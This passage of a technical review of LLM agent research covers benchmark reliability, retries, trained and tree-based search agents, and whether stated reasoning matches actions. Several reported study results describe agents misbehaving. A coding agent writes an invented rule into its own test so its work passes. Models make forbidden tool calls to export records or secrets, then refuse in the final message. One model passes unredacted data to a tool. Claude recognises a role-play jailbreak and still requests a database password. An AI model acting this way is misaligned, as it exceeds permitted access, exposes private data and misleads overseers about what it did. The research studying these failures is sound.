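### Mistakes in the test

Some of the failures came from faulty tasks, which can make a good agent fail every time. Rabanser and colleagues cite a later check that found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, such as wrong reference outcomes or ambiguous instructions.

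The simulated customer makes mistakes too. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a successor to *τ-bench* that adds tasks set at a telephone company, examined 100 airline conversations and found that in 13 of them the simulated customer made an error that prevented success, such as asking for something that contradicted its instructions. If such errors occurred at random, even a perfect agent would complete only 0.87^8, or about 33%, of tasks eight times in a row. The true ceiling is probably higher, because the errors are likely to cluster in a few confusing tasks, and Yao and colleagues had blamed the customer for at most 4% of the failures they sampled. Still, pass^k magnifies random faults in the test as well as in the agent.

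### Scores on the successors

In the telephone tasks, the customer also has tools, so the agent may have to talk someone through a step it cannot do itself, such as switching off airplane mode. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 49% of these tasks on average, about the same as in the airline tasks, but its pass^k fell faster as k rose, which means it was less reliable when the same task was repeated.

That set of tasks is now nearly solved. LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 99.3%. At that average, pass^8 must be at least 0.993^8, or 94.5%, however the failures are distributed across tasks.

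Barres and colleagues released a third version of the benchmark in March 2026, with harder tasks set at a bank. The agent has to find the rules, and even some of its tools, in about 700 documents. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2, using one search method, completed an average of 24.7% of the 97 tasks over four runs, and 13.4% in all four. Claude Opus 4.5, when given the necessary documents at the start, averaged 39.7% and completed 26.8% in all four runs. About two thirds of its successes therefore came from tasks it never failed, which suggests that its failures came mainly from tasks it could not do reliably, rather than from random slips across all tasks.

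The average on the banking tasks has since doubled. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, lists Qwen3.8 Max at 51.3%. We can infer little about consistency from this average, because pass^4 could still be anywhere from 7% to 51%.

Ranking models by pass^k can also change which one comes first. On CAR-bench's Dev Set Leaderboard, which covers in-car assistants, GPT-5.2 has the highest average single-run score at 68%, just ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 at 67%. When a model must succeed at the same task three times in a row, Claude leads with 58% and GPT-5.2 drops to third with 53%.

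### Consistency, rewording and confidence

Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, five times on each task. They used the 26 airline tasks without known errors and 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. The GAIA agents worked in a ReAct-style loop.

They conclude that two years of rapid progress in accuracy brought only small improvements in reliability. Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely on GAIA. Outcomes varied between runs even when the team set the temperature to zero, because small differences in arithmetic and server load can still change a model's output. Agents mostly took the same kinds of action in each run, but in a different order.

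Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task, which makes their behaviour vary more. Another possible reason is that a model too weak for a task can score highly by failing every time. The scale also slightly overstates consistency. With only five runs, an agent that succeeds half the time at random would score about 0.2 on average, although its true consistency is zero.

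When Rabanser and colleagues made tools fail at random with a probability of 20%, most models did nearly as well as before. Rewording the requests caused more trouble for some of them. In Princeton HAL's results page *Robustness on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, one agent completed 59.2% of the tasks in their original wording but only about 50% when the requests were reworded. Another agent completed just 44.6% in the original wording but lost only about one percentage point.

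After each task, the agents also rated their confidence. Both the calibration and the discrimination of these ratings matter. Calibration means that tasks rated 80% succeed about 80% of the time. Discrimination is the chance that the agent gave a higher rating to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time and always answers "80%" is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings can't be used to tell which results are wrong.

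Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination generally improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. This is bad news for retries, because an agent that chooses among its own attempts has to tell the good ones from the bad. (The study compared ratings across different tasks, and choosing between two attempts at the same task may be harder or easier.)

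### What retries and revisions cost

Simhadri (2026), in *What Moves the Pareto Frontier in Tool-Using Agents?*, a student workshop paper, compared several ways of spending more computation on a ReAct agent. All of them used Gemini 2.5 Flash. The tests were HotpotQA and FEVER, where the agent searches Wikipedia, and the grade-school maths problems of GSM8K, where its only working tool is a calculator. The table shows accuracy, with the number of tokens relative to a single ReAct run in brackets:

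| Method | HotpotQA | FEVER | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, one run | 38.3% | 62.2% | 75.7% |
| One run, then a revised answer | 39.2% (1.4×) | 63.7% (1.7×) | 85.9% (1.3×) |
| Three runs, majority vote | 44.4% (3.0×) | 63.3% (3.1×) | 79.2% (3.1×) |
| Three runs, combined by the model | 42.8% (3.9×) | 66.7% (4.3×) | 87.7% (3.8×) |
| Reflexion, up to seven runs | 46.0% (5.1×) | 78.4% (5.3×) | 84.7% (1.5×) |

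Revision gave the largest gain per extra token on the maths problems. The model reread its finished trajectory and could rewrite the answer without using any more tools. This raised accuracy by ten percentage points and used 28% more tokens, or about 10,000 extra tokens for each additional correct answer. Combining three runs raised accuracy by two more points but used about 85,000 extra tokens for each additional correct answer, measured against plain ReAct.

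On the Wikipedia tasks, the gain from revision was too small to distinguish from chance. Rereading a trajectory cannot supply a fact the agent never found. According to Simhadri, repeated runs often retrieved similar evidence and made similar mistakes. Majority voting on HotpotQA used about 300,000 extra tokens for each additional correct answer.

Reflexion scored highest on HotpotQA and FEVER, but it had an answer key that stopped it as soon as it was right. This helps especially on FEVER, which has only three possible verdicts, so an agent with up to seven attempts could reach the right one just by changing its answer. Simhadri acknowledges that accuracy would be lower and cost higher in real use. Even with the key, Reflexion solved slightly fewer maths problems than a single revision did.

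The paper describes sampling as more expensive than Reflexion on HotpotQA, but in its own figures voting used 40% fewer tokens, scored only 1.6 points lower, and did not use an answer key. Voting may be the better choice there for a user who can run the task three times.

None of the methods ran under a fixed token budget. Simhadri reconstructed the budgets from the logs afterwards, counting the questions that used the fewest tokens first. A live system could not do this because it does not know in advance how many tokens each question will use. On that basis, a single ReAct run was the best option when tokens were scarce. The study did not include tree search or report pass^k.

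### When extra attempts raise pass^k

Suppose an agent completes a task 70% of the time and can safely repeat it until a check accepts the result. Let p be the agent's success rate, a the share of correct results that the check accepts, and b the share of wrong results that it accepts. If q is the chance that an accepted result is correct, then

q / (1 − q) = p / (1 − p) × a / b

The check multiplies the odds of success by a/b. If it accepts right and wrong results equally often, a/b is 1 and the extra attempts achieve nothing. Running the whole procedure eight times gives a pass^8 of q^8:

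| Check | Accepted results that are correct | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts right and wrong results equally often | 70% | 6% |
| Accepts 90% of correct and 50% of wrong results | 81% | 18% |
| Accepts 90% of correct and 10% of wrong results | 95% | 69% |
| The same, but shares a third of the agent's errors | 85% | 28% |
| Makes no mistakes | 100% | 100% |

In the fourth row, a third of the wrong results come from a mistake that the check also makes, so it accepts 90% of those as well. That alone cuts pass^8 from 69% to 28%. More attempts would not help, because the check would keep accepting the same mistake. An agent that misreads a rule every time a certain task comes up will fail that task every time, and a check that misreads the rule in the same way will not catch the failure.

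In one of the banking tasks, a customer says the bank has approved all their disputes, although the system shows that one is still under review. Many agents pay out the credit without checking. An evaluator would likely believe the customer too and approve the payment, but a few lines of code that read the dispute's status would block it.

*τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) contains a clearer example of shared errors. Coding agents had to build a customer-service agent from a company's records and test it themselves. One coding agent could not find a document that the records mentioned, so it made up the missing rule and got it wrong. It then wrote that rule into its own test and adjusted the service agent until it passed, which left the same error in both.

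The more often an agent is right, the less accurate its checks need to be. When GPT-4 checked its own Game of 24 answers, it accepted about 79% of the correct ones and 10% of the wrong ones. Those checks were of little use when only one answer in 20 was correct. For an agent that is right 70% of the time, the same error rates would raise the success rate to about 95%, if the errors were independent.

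Voting, by contrast, needs no check, and it can improve pass^k without improving average accuracy. Suppose an agent answers yes-or-no questions, with a 60% chance of being right on half of them and a 40% chance on the other half. If it takes the majority of five answers each time, its average accuracy stays at 50%, but its pass^4 rises from about 8% to 11%. Voting makes the agent right more often on the easier questions and less often on the harder ones. The gain here is small for five times the work.

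The same reasoning applies to the branches of a search tree, except that the evaluator has to choose at every step, often before the result is known. In customer service, it also has to choose before any action that changes the database. In the τ^τ-bench experiments, 92% of automatically built agents used a single tool loop with no branching. In one test on the telephone tasks, a one-line hint to sort requests by type and review tool calls raised the score from 31% to 67%. The hint combined two changes, so the review may account for only part of the gain, but the test shows that checks can be added to a single loop without a search tree.

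None of the studies described so far measures pass^k for tree search and ReAct at equal cost. The closest evidence is Kapoor and colleagues' comparison on programming problems, where the overall score varied more between runs for LATS than for much cheaper retries. The comparison did not measure how often a problem was solved in every run. A direct test would give both methods the same model, tools, evaluator and token budget, let ReAct use its budget for retries, and run each complete procedure several times on every task.

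## Agents trained to reason between actions and choose their own branches

Most agents so far have relied on a prompt to make the model write thoughts between actions, or on a program to decide which branch to try next. Developers can instead train a model to reason between actions or choose its own branches by rewarding attempts that end well. Leading commercial models now routinely reason between tool calls. Training a model to choose its own branches is newer, and the evidence for it comes from small models.

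### Learning when to search

The small PaLM models in the original ReAct experiments learned by copying successful trajectories. Reinforcement learning doesn't need these examples, because the model makes its own attempts, a program scores each one, and training makes the choices in the higher-scoring attempts more likely.

In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used this approach to teach Qwen2.5, a family of small open models, to answer questions with a search engine. They prompted the model to reason each time it got new information, then either search again or answer. When the model writes a query, the program fetches three Wikipedia passages, adds them to the text and lets the model continue. The model earns a reward of 1 if its answer exactly matches the reference and 0 otherwise, with no separate score for its thoughts or queries.

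Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is one way to learn from such rewards. The model attempts the same question several times, and the program compares each attempt's reward, R_i, with the rewards of the whole group:

advantage of attempt i = (R_i − group mean) / group standard deviation

If two of eight attempts are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right attempt gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training raises the probability of the tokens the model wrote in the right attempts and lowers it for those in the wrong ones, with a limit on the size of each update. If all eight attempts are right or all eight are wrong, the model learns nothing from the rewards.

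This is a crude way to assign credit, because a pointless search in a successful attempt gets as much credit as the search that found the answer. Over thousands of attempts, though, useful searches should appear in successful attempts more often than pointless ones. The model can then learn when another search is worthwhile without anyone labelling the individual steps. *ReSearch* (2025) describes a similar method that also uses GRPO and gives the model no reasoning steps to imitate.

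Jin and colleagues excluded the Wikipedia passages in the model's context from the training loss because the model did not write them. Their best 7-billion-parameter model averaged 43.1% across seven sets of questions, compared with 34.3% when the loss included the passages.

Neither the search engine nor the training was enough alone. Without further training, a model of the same size averaged 30.4% when it received retrieved passages once, and 23.9% with IRCoT, a prompting method that alternates reasoning and retrieval much as ReAct does. It averaged 27.6% after reinforcement learning without a search engine. On HotpotQA, the trained model scored 43.3% and the far larger PaLM-540B with ReAct scored 27.4%, but the trained model had practiced on HotpotQA questions and had a better search tool.

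During the first 100 training steps, the model's responses became shorter as it dropped filler words. They then grew longer as it made more searches, and its rewards rose sharply. The prompt had allowed repeated searches from the start, but the model had to learn to use them.

Those results come from PPO, an older method that trains a second model to predict the reward and uses the prediction in place of the group average. GRPO learned faster, but its training sometimes collapsed after many steps, so Jin and colleagues preferred PPO. The final scores don't clearly favour either method, though GRPO did slightly better on three of the four models they trained.

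### Thought, action and observation as a formula

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *DLLM-Searcher*, give a compact formal statement of the loop that search agents now use. The context starts as H_0 = (S, Q), the system prompt and the user's question. In round n, a model f with parameters θ produces a thought T_n and an action A_n, and the environment returns an observation O_n:

(T_n, A_n) = f_θ(H_(n−1))

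H_n = (H_(n−1), T_n, A_n, O_n)

The loop ends when the action is a final answer. Every round here contains a thought, whereas in the 2022 version a thought was a separate move that the agent could skip. In the formula, prompting changes S and training changes θ.

Zhao and colleagues trained their model on example attempts, rather than using rewards the way Search-R1 does. They first trained it to imitate 3,977 successful trajectories from a stronger model, then trained it on 2,237 questions for which it had produced one right and one wrong attempt. Before this training, the model failed all 500 HotpotQA test questions in the first round because it could not produce a valid tool call. After the imitation stage, 57.2% of its answers contained the reference answer, and this rose to 60.4% after training on the paired attempts.

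Zhao and colleagues used a diffusion language model, which can fill in a passage in any order rather than from left to right. They made it write the tool call first and think while the search was running. The agent finished 13% to 22% sooner with almost no loss of accuracy. In the finished text, the thought still appears before the tool call, although the model wrote it afterwards.

When Zhao and colleagues prompted ordinary Qwen3 models to write the tool call before the thought, accuracy fell noticeably. The unfamiliar order may have caused some of the drop, but the result suggests that ordinary models write better tool calls after writing a thought. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the diffusion model can use reasoning it has not yet written down.

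### How current models reason between tool calls

Anthropic's Claude models can reason before the first tool call and again after each result. *Steering thinking* says the model evaluates each result before deciding what to do next. The model decides whether a step needs any thinking, and developers can use an effort setting to influence how often it thinks. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, developers cannot turn thinking off on several recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2. An earlier Anthropic post described a similar step that used a separate "think" tool, which let Claude stop during a long chain of tool calls and check whether it had the information it needed.

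The developer's program must return Claude's thinking to the model, complete and unmodified, with each tool result. The program receives the full reasoning only in encrypted form. A user can see at most a summary written by a different model, and many recent models return no thinking text unless the developer asks for it. A person cannot correct Claude by editing its thoughts, as was possible with a ReAct agent in 2022. The user can instead read short progress notes, which Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* describes as covering what the model just found and what it is doing next.

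OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* describes models that can keep reasoning or call other tools while one tool is running. This saves waiting time, much as Zhao and colleagues' method does. Developers can preserve the model's reasoning from one call to the next, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol have no setting that turns reasoning off. OpenAI has also trained GPT-6 Astra to delegate parts of a task to other agents that work in parallel, unlike tree search, where the branches are competing attempts at the same task.

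### How a TreeFlex agent steers its search

In LATS, the model scores the branches and a formula chooses among them. *TreeFlex* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) removes both the scores and the formula. Its method, which Meta released in October 2026, lets the model read a summary of everything the search has found, pick a place to resume and write an instruction for what to do there.

The same model works in two roles. In the Reflection role, it sees the original task and a short card describing each saved node. In the Execution role, it sees only the path to one node, and it does the actual work with search or programming tools. A search repeats these steps:

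1. In Reflection, the model chooses a node and writes an instruction.
2. The program restores the context and any files saved at that node.
3. In Execution, the model follows the instruction until it either saves its progress as a new node or proposes a final answer.
4. Back in Reflection, the model reads the result. It can approve a proposed answer, which ends the search, or choose another node.

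The model can resume the newest node to search deeper, an older node to start a new branch there, or the root to start again from the beginning. It can therefore switch between behaving like a depth-first search and a breadth-first search. In the experiments, it could make at most ten of these choices.

One task was to identify a song from several clues, including that its video had appeared in a December between 2013 and 2016. The model soon found "Porz Goret" by Yann Tiersen, but dated the video to December 2016 without evidence. It then found press releases from December 2015 and wrongly treated them as a conflict. It returned to the root to look for another candidate, found none, and went back to the node with the press releases. There it noted that 2015 was within the range and submitted the correct answer.

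This method suits both kinds of task in the experiments because reading documents changes nothing, and when the agent repairs software, the program can restore an earlier copy of the code. An agent that sends messages or places orders would still face the problem of actions it cannot undo.

### One complete search as one training sample

GRPO normally compares attempts that are each one continuous text. A TreeFlex search consists of several texts, because the model resumes from different saved contexts. Joining these texts into one would train the model on histories it never saw during the search.

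Li and colleagues solve this by treating each complete search as one sample. The model runs eight searches for the same task, and each search gets a reward of 1 or 0 for its final result. GRPO then compares the eight rewards to give each search an advantage, which applies to everything the model wrote in that search, both in choosing nodes and in working at them.

The program calculates the probability of each token from the exact context in which the model wrote it. It trains the model on that token once, even if several branches later build on it. As in Search-R1, it does not train the model to produce text that the model only read, such as tool results and restored context.

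Bad steps in successful searches also earn less reward. A failed tool call reduces the reward for that step from 1 to 0. In the research tasks, a search unrelated to the current instruction reduces the step's reward to 0.8. If two of the eight searches succeed, the unrelated step has an advantage of 1.27 instead of 1.73, so training still reinforces it, but less strongly. No reward depends on whether the agent branches or backtracks.

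### TreeFlex on research questions

BrowseComp-Plus is a set of research questions that require evidence from several documents in a fixed collection. Li and colleagues used it to compare TreeFlex with ReAct and with FoldAgent, in which an agent hands subtasks to temporary branches and keeps only their reports. They trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, separately for each method and ran each trained version eight times on each of 150 test questions. Each method was limited to about 32,000 tokens of working context.

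| Method | Correct before training | Correct after training | Solved at least once in eight, after training | Searches and document reads per run, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 36.2% | 41.5% | 56.0% | 5.4 |
| FoldAgent | 33.1% | 42.8% | 55.3% | 12.8 |
| TreeFlex | 43.6% | 48.8% | 66.0% | 30.4 |

TreeFlex's lead over ReAct was 7.4 points before training and 7.3 points after it. The lead therefore seems to come from the tree and the extra searching it involves, rather than from learning to guide the search better.

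The tree and the training also improved different things. Dividing the average score by the share of questions solved at least once gives the average success rate on those questions. Training raised it from 65% to 74% for ReAct and from 67% to 74% for TreeFlex, while the share of questions solved at least once hardly changed for either method. Training made the agents more consistent on questions they could already solve, and the tree let them solve more questions. (TreeFlex's extra questions are probably hard ones, which would lower its average.)

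The gains came mainly on the harder questions. On the 67 questions that a separate ReAct agent had failed in all eight attempts, TreeFlex scored 13.4% and ReAct 3.9%. The gap was wider on 25 questions of medium difficulty, where TreeFlex scored 42.0% and ReAct 28.5%, but with so few questions it could be chance. On the 58 easiest questions, the scores were 92.7% and 90.5%, a difference that could also be chance.

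Running out of context was not the main reason ReAct failed. Li and colleagues also trained a version with a context of about 254,000 tokens, and it scored only 42.7%.

TreeFlex made nearly six times as many searches and document reads as ReAct, so a fairer comparison gives ReAct several attempts and takes the most common answer. Five ReAct runs together used 27.0 calls per question and scored 44.0%, while one TreeFlex run used 30.4 calls and scored 48.8%. Six ReAct runs used slightly more calls than TreeFlex and scored about 4.5 points less. That gap is just large enough to be unlikely to be chance, but TreeFlex also generated 14% more tokens than the six runs. TreeFlex scored 3.5 points more than a vote among three FoldAgent runs, which used more calls and slightly more tokens, but that difference could be chance.

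Retries helped ReAct so little because the runs kept finding the same evidence. Eight ReAct runs together opened 34% of the documents that contained relevant evidence, the same share as a single TreeFlex run. Simhadri found a similar problem when several ReAct agents voted on HotpotQA answers. In TreeFlex, the model can read what earlier branches found and search for something else.

Li and colleagues' results support using a tree for these questions. The results don't show that the model chooses branches better than a formula would, because the experiments did not include LATS or any other fixed tree search.

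### TreeSeeker against a fixed tree search

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *TreeSeeker*, do include LATS in their comparison. Their method, which came out of Microsoft in June 2026, also organises web research as a tree, but it relies on prompts instead of training. The model first divides a question into sub-goals and proposes alternative ways to reach each one. In each round, it then chooses one of three operations for every sub-goal that is ready:

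- Exploit continues a promising branch.
- Explore tries an uncertain alternative.
- Prune stops a poor line of work and returns to an earlier point, leaving a short note about what went wrong.

In one example, the agent was looking for administrative areas in Xinjiang, and on one branch it kept confusing prefectures with the smaller counties. It pruned that branch, noted the confusion and returned to the point before the branch began.

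To choose an operation, the model rates its value, uncertainty and risk as low, medium or high, which count as 0, 1 and 2. The score is

value + uncertainty − risk

Continuing a branch scores 2, with high value, low uncertainty and low risk. Trying a new source scores 3, with medium value, high uncertainty and low risk, so the agent chooses that. Higher uncertainty raises an operation's score, much as LATS gives a bonus to rarely visited nodes.

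TreeSeeker's published prompt is less strict than this formula and leaves part of the choice to the model's judgement. The model is instructed to make the ratings and then choose, preferring a promising path when uncertainty is low. A fixed rule also requires the agent to abandon its accumulated work on a path after selecting it 12 times without useful evidence.

The table shows results with GPT-5.2 on two sets of web research questions. The BrowseComp scores come from a random sample of 100 questions, and the token counts are for XBench-DeepSearch.

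| Method | XBench-DeepSearch | BrowseComp | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| LATS | 31.0% | 16.0% | 1.36 million |
| IterResearch | 44.0% | 35.3% | 0.41 million |
| Flash-Searcher | 50.7% | 43.0% | 1.47 million |
| TreeSeeker | 56.3% | 47.0% | 1.42 million |

TreeSeeker scored 25 points higher than LATS on XBench-DeepSearch with 4% more tokens. This is good evidence that a fixed tree search can use its budget badly. The evidence that the choice of branches caused the gain is weaker, because TreeSeeker also divides the question into sub-goals and made almost three times as many tool calls.

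A separate test better isolates the effect of branching. When Shi and colleagues let TreeSeeker only continue existing branches, its score fell from 56.3% to 48.0%. The score fell less, to 52.0%, when the model could still branch and return but did not rate the options first. Pruning made up only about 5% of the agent's decisions, so most of the benefit may come from trying alternatives rather than from backtracking.

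IterResearch follows a single path and rewrites its working notes after each round. It beat LATS using less than a third as many tokens, so a well-organised single path can do better than a tree. Three IterResearch runs would use fewer tokens than one TreeSeeker run, but the comparison does not include a vote among three runs.

### Search inside the model and outside it

Reasoning models can already switch approaches within a single response, which may reduce the need for an external tree search. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya (2026), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, conclude that these models now do part of the search internally. They think the role of external programs is increasingly to enforce safety rules, save the state of the task and control access to tools. They support these conclusions with descriptions of existing systems, not an experiment.

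Researchers have reconstructed search trees from game-playing models, which is good evidence that models search in their written reasoning. Several groups have also trained models on search procedures written out as text, including the dead ends. Anthropic says that Claude "abandons paths that do not hold up", but users can't check how often this happens because they see only summaries of its reasoning.

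An outer tree may still help, because when a model abandons an approach in its written reasoning, that reasoning stays in its context and any file it has edited stays edited. TreeFlex removes the abandoned work from the Execution context and restores the file. An agent in a single loop can often reverse an edit with another command, so it doesn't always need a tree to restore a file.

For small puzzles such as the Game of 24, where the prompt contains everything the model needs, search within the model's own reasoning has largely replaced tree search. In a research task, the agent can't learn what is in an unopened document by reasoning, so it still has to open it.

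The BrowseComp-Plus results don't settle the question for reasoning models, because the trained ReAct agent generated only about 830 tokens per run and so had little room to search internally. TreeSeeker's results are weak evidence that better models can still benefit from better control of their branches. Its lead over Flash-Searcher, which explores several paths on a fixed schedule, was about 2 points with the older GPT-4.1 and 3 to 6 points with GPT-5.2. Gaps this small could be due to chance, and this comparison doesn't include a single-loop agent.

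Li and colleagues' software experiments come closer to a direct test, because they used Qwen3.5-9B with its thinking mode on. The agents had to fix 500 real problems in Python projects from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. Without task-specific training, TreeFlex solved 51.1%. FoldAgent solved 31.7% with its original prompt. It almost never created a branch, and 96% of its runs ended because the context was full. With a new prompt that told it to delegate work in small steps, it solved 49.5%.

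That version of FoldAgent could not restore earlier code, yet it came within 1.6 points of TreeFlex, a difference that could be due to chance. Their run times were also similar, at 21.9 minutes for FoldAgent and 24.8 for TreeFlex. A reasoning model, then, gained little or nothing from being able to return to an earlier state. FoldAgent still used temporary branches, so this comparison does not test a plain ReAct loop.

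After training, TreeFlex solved 54.9% of the problems and the step-by-step FoldAgent solved 45.2%. This gap is too large to be chance, but it overstates the value of the tree. Training rewarded FoldAgent only when it formally submitted its work, while the test also counted correct code it had not submitted. FoldAgent learned to submit more often and solved fewer problems overall. Its runs also took 10.0 minutes each, compared with 29.3 for TreeFlex.

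More branching did not reliably produce better results either. Li and colleagues trained seven versions of TreeFlex on the research questions with slightly different settings. Near the end of training, the version that branched most did so in 83% of its searches and scored 46.7% on the test, while the one that branched least did so in 44% and scored 46.4%. On the software tasks, TreeFlex returned to an earlier node in 43% of runs before training and only 12% after, even though the trained agent solved more problems. It may have made fewer mistakes that required going back, or learned to fix mistakes without leaving its current branch.

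## Whether stated reasoning matches the actions taken

An agent that reasons between its actions leaves a written record, which Yao and colleagues counted among the advantages of ReAct. Someone who wants to know why an agent refused a return can read the thought it wrote just before refusing. But this record can mislead in several ways.

Suppose a shop's agent writes that an order arrived 40 days ago, that the shop accepts returns for 30 days, and that it will therefore refuse the return. If it then files the return anyway, its action does not match its stated decision. If it instead writes the same two facts but decides to accept the return, its decision does not follow from its stated reasons. The stated reasons, decision and action may also be consistent even though the agent actually refused because the customer was rude, which does not appear in its thought.

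*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) defines stated reasoning as faithful if it "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". Researchers can't read that process directly, so they have to test for faithfulness indirectly. It is easier to check whether the stated reasons, the decision and the action agree, because all three can be read directly.

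### Stated decisions and actions in poker

*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) made these easier checks in simulated Texas Hold'em. Language models filled all four seats, and the program reset everyone's chips after each hand so that one hand did not affect the next. The three models used were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-Reasoner, which was trained to reason at length.

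In the most detailed version, Haiku and DeepSeek had to write four labelled lines before each action:

- EQUITY, the agent's estimate of its chance of winning the pot
- POT_ODDS, the price of staying in the hand as a share of the pot after paying it
- RULE, a restatement of the rule for choosing an action
- DECISION, which is fold, check, call or raise

The agent then gave the action in a separate format for the program to execute. The stated decision and the action disagreed in 0.7% of cases for Haiku, 1.4% for DeepSeek, and 1.8% for Flash-Lite, which wrote a decision line after ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

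Wang also tried a cruder way of finding the stated decision. A program searched the model's free text for phrases such as "should raise" and used the last one it found. By that method, words and actions disagreed 26.4% of the time for Haiku and 22.0% for Flash-Lite. Most of this came from the program, because a model that weighs up its options mentions several actions it does not take. (DeepSeek's reasoning arrives in a separate field, so the program had almost nothing to search.)

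The comparison is most direct for Flash-Lite, where both methods seem to have scored the same decisions. Judging by the sample sizes, Haiku's 0.7% comes from the run with four labelled lines and its 26.4% from an earlier run with a different prompt. Even so, a study that infers an agent's decision from unstructured prose can easily report unfaithfulness that isn't there.

An agreement rate of around 99% is also less impressive than it sounds, because the decision line comes almost immediately before the action and the agent only has to repeat one word. ReAct thoughts are usually less specific and less like commands, and in the original experiments the shopping agent wrote about a pack of 6 before clicking on the pack of 16. DeepSeek also left out the decision line in 38% of its responses, and it is unknown whether those would have matched.

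### Decisions that contradict the agent's own rule

The agents did much worse at deriving a decision from their own reasons. Suppose the pot holds 50 chips and the agent must pay 10 to stay in. The pot odds are 10 / (50 + 10) = 0.167, so an agent that calls will break even if it wins one time in six. The rule in the prompt was to fold if the agent's equity was below the pot odds, raise if it was more than 0.05 above them, and call otherwise.

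In one hand, Haiku wrote an equity of 0.42 and pot odds of 0.167, so the threshold for raising was 0.217, far below its equity. Haiku restated the rule correctly, but then wrote that it would call because the hand had only "marginal strength against multiple opponents", and it called. The action matched the stated decision, but the decision contradicted the rule Haiku had written one line earlier.

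To find out how common this was, Wang compared each decision with the one the rule would give if the equity came from 500 simulated deals. Haiku agreed with this reference in 62.1% of 1,928 decisions. The table shows what went wrong in the errors that Wang could interpret, 653 for Haiku and 466 for DeepSeek:

| Cause | Haiku | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Equity estimate off by more than 0.15 | 37.8% | 51.5% |
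| Misapplied its own stated rule | 33.4% | 8.4% |
| Close call near a threshold | 28.8% | 40.1% |

In 99.5% of Haiku's 218 misapplications, the rule called for a raise and Haiku did something more passive. Its stated equity was above the raising threshold by 0.19 on average, so these were not slips on close calls. Wang argues that a model that couldn't compare two numbers would make mistakes in both directions, and that Haiku instead let vague doubts about the hand override the arithmetic.

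That is plausible, but the rule is also part of the cause. When there is no bet to match, the pot odds are zero, so the rule requires a raise with any hand that has more than a 5% chance of winning, even though a good player would often check. Haiku's cautious play may therefore have been better than following the rule, although it still contradicted what Haiku had written. Because the rule requires raises so often, the agent has few chances to be too aggressive, so the 99.5% may reflect the rule as well as the model.

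The check is only partly independent of whether the reference is correct. Wang calls it independent because it compares the agent's decision with the agent's own numbers, but it counts only decisions that the reference marked as wrong, so it misses any case in which the agent broke its own rule and happened to agree with the reference.

Wang gave some Haiku agents a stricter instruction to apply the rule mechanically, without caveats about the quality of the hand, and to raise above the threshold even if the hand looked weak. With this instruction, misapplications fell from 13.9% to 6.8% of decisions, and agreement with the reference rose from 60.6% to 68.8%. Haiku could evidently follow the rule more often than it did by default. Almost all the remaining misapplications were still cautious.

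These results come from one game, and only two models wrote out the labelled lines. Requiring those lines may change how a model decides. The large difference between Haiku and DeepSeek is a good reason not to expect the same error rates in another model, let alone another task. The method should transfer to other tasks more easily than the error rates, because a refund agent could also write down the facts, the shop's rule and its decision, and a program could compare them.

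### Voicing a risk and acting anyway

An agent's words and actions agree much less when it faces a request it has learned to refuse. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six models tools for reading and changing records in six fields, including medicine, finance and law. They tried to talk the models into forbidden actions, such as exporting patients' records. The tools returned invented data. A program checked every tool call against fixed rules and searched the agent's final message for a refusal.

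In one version, the system prompt told the models to check that each call was authorised and to explain any refusal. Even then, in 219 of about 4,500 runs, the model refused in its final message after making a forbidden call. Some models did this far more often when the prompt encouraged them to use tools. Under that prompt, GPT-5.2 had made a forbidden call in 211 of the 266 runs in which it refused (79.3%), compared with 7.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

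The final message came after the tool calls, so some of these agents may have looked up the data and then withheld it. Cartagena and Teixeira still count the lookup as a violation, which is reasonable because a real database would already have returned the records. That explanation does not fit some other runs, in which GPT-5.2 blacked out personal details in its message to the user but passed the real details to a tool.

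Claude's failures were different in that Claude recognised the risk in its reasoning before making the forbidden call in 222 of the 254 failures examined. It made such a call in roughly one run in six. In one example, a user asked it to play an "evil confidant" who ignores security policies. Claude wrote that this was an attempt to get around its safety guidelines and that it should not play along. It then reasoned that it could use the tools normally and "let the access controls handle whether the user has permission", and requested four production secrets, including a database password.

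The count of 222 is rough because it comes from a keyword search that nobody checked against human readers' judgments. In legal scenarios, the search put 99% of failures in this category, perhaps because it matched words like "privilege" and "confidentiality".

Claude's reasoning in the password example may well have been faithful. Claude said it was going ahead because something else would stop the request if necessary, and its action fits that reason. But the reason contradicted the warning a few lines earlier. Someone who read the full reasoning could have seen the danger before the call went out. With GPT-5.2's refusals, someone who read only the final message would have believed that nothing had happened.

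The safest remedy in both cases is to check the call itself. When Cartagena and Teixeira used a program to block forbidden calls and remove personal data from the results, far less private information reached the final messages (6 to 31 percentage points less under the neutral prompt), though the models attempted forbidden calls about as often as before.

### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

An agent's stated reasons may not have influenced its choice, even if they come before the action in the text and agree with both the decision and the action. For example, a poker agent holding two aces might raise regardless of the equity estimate it writes down. The aces would then explain both a high estimate and the raise, without the estimate causing the raise.

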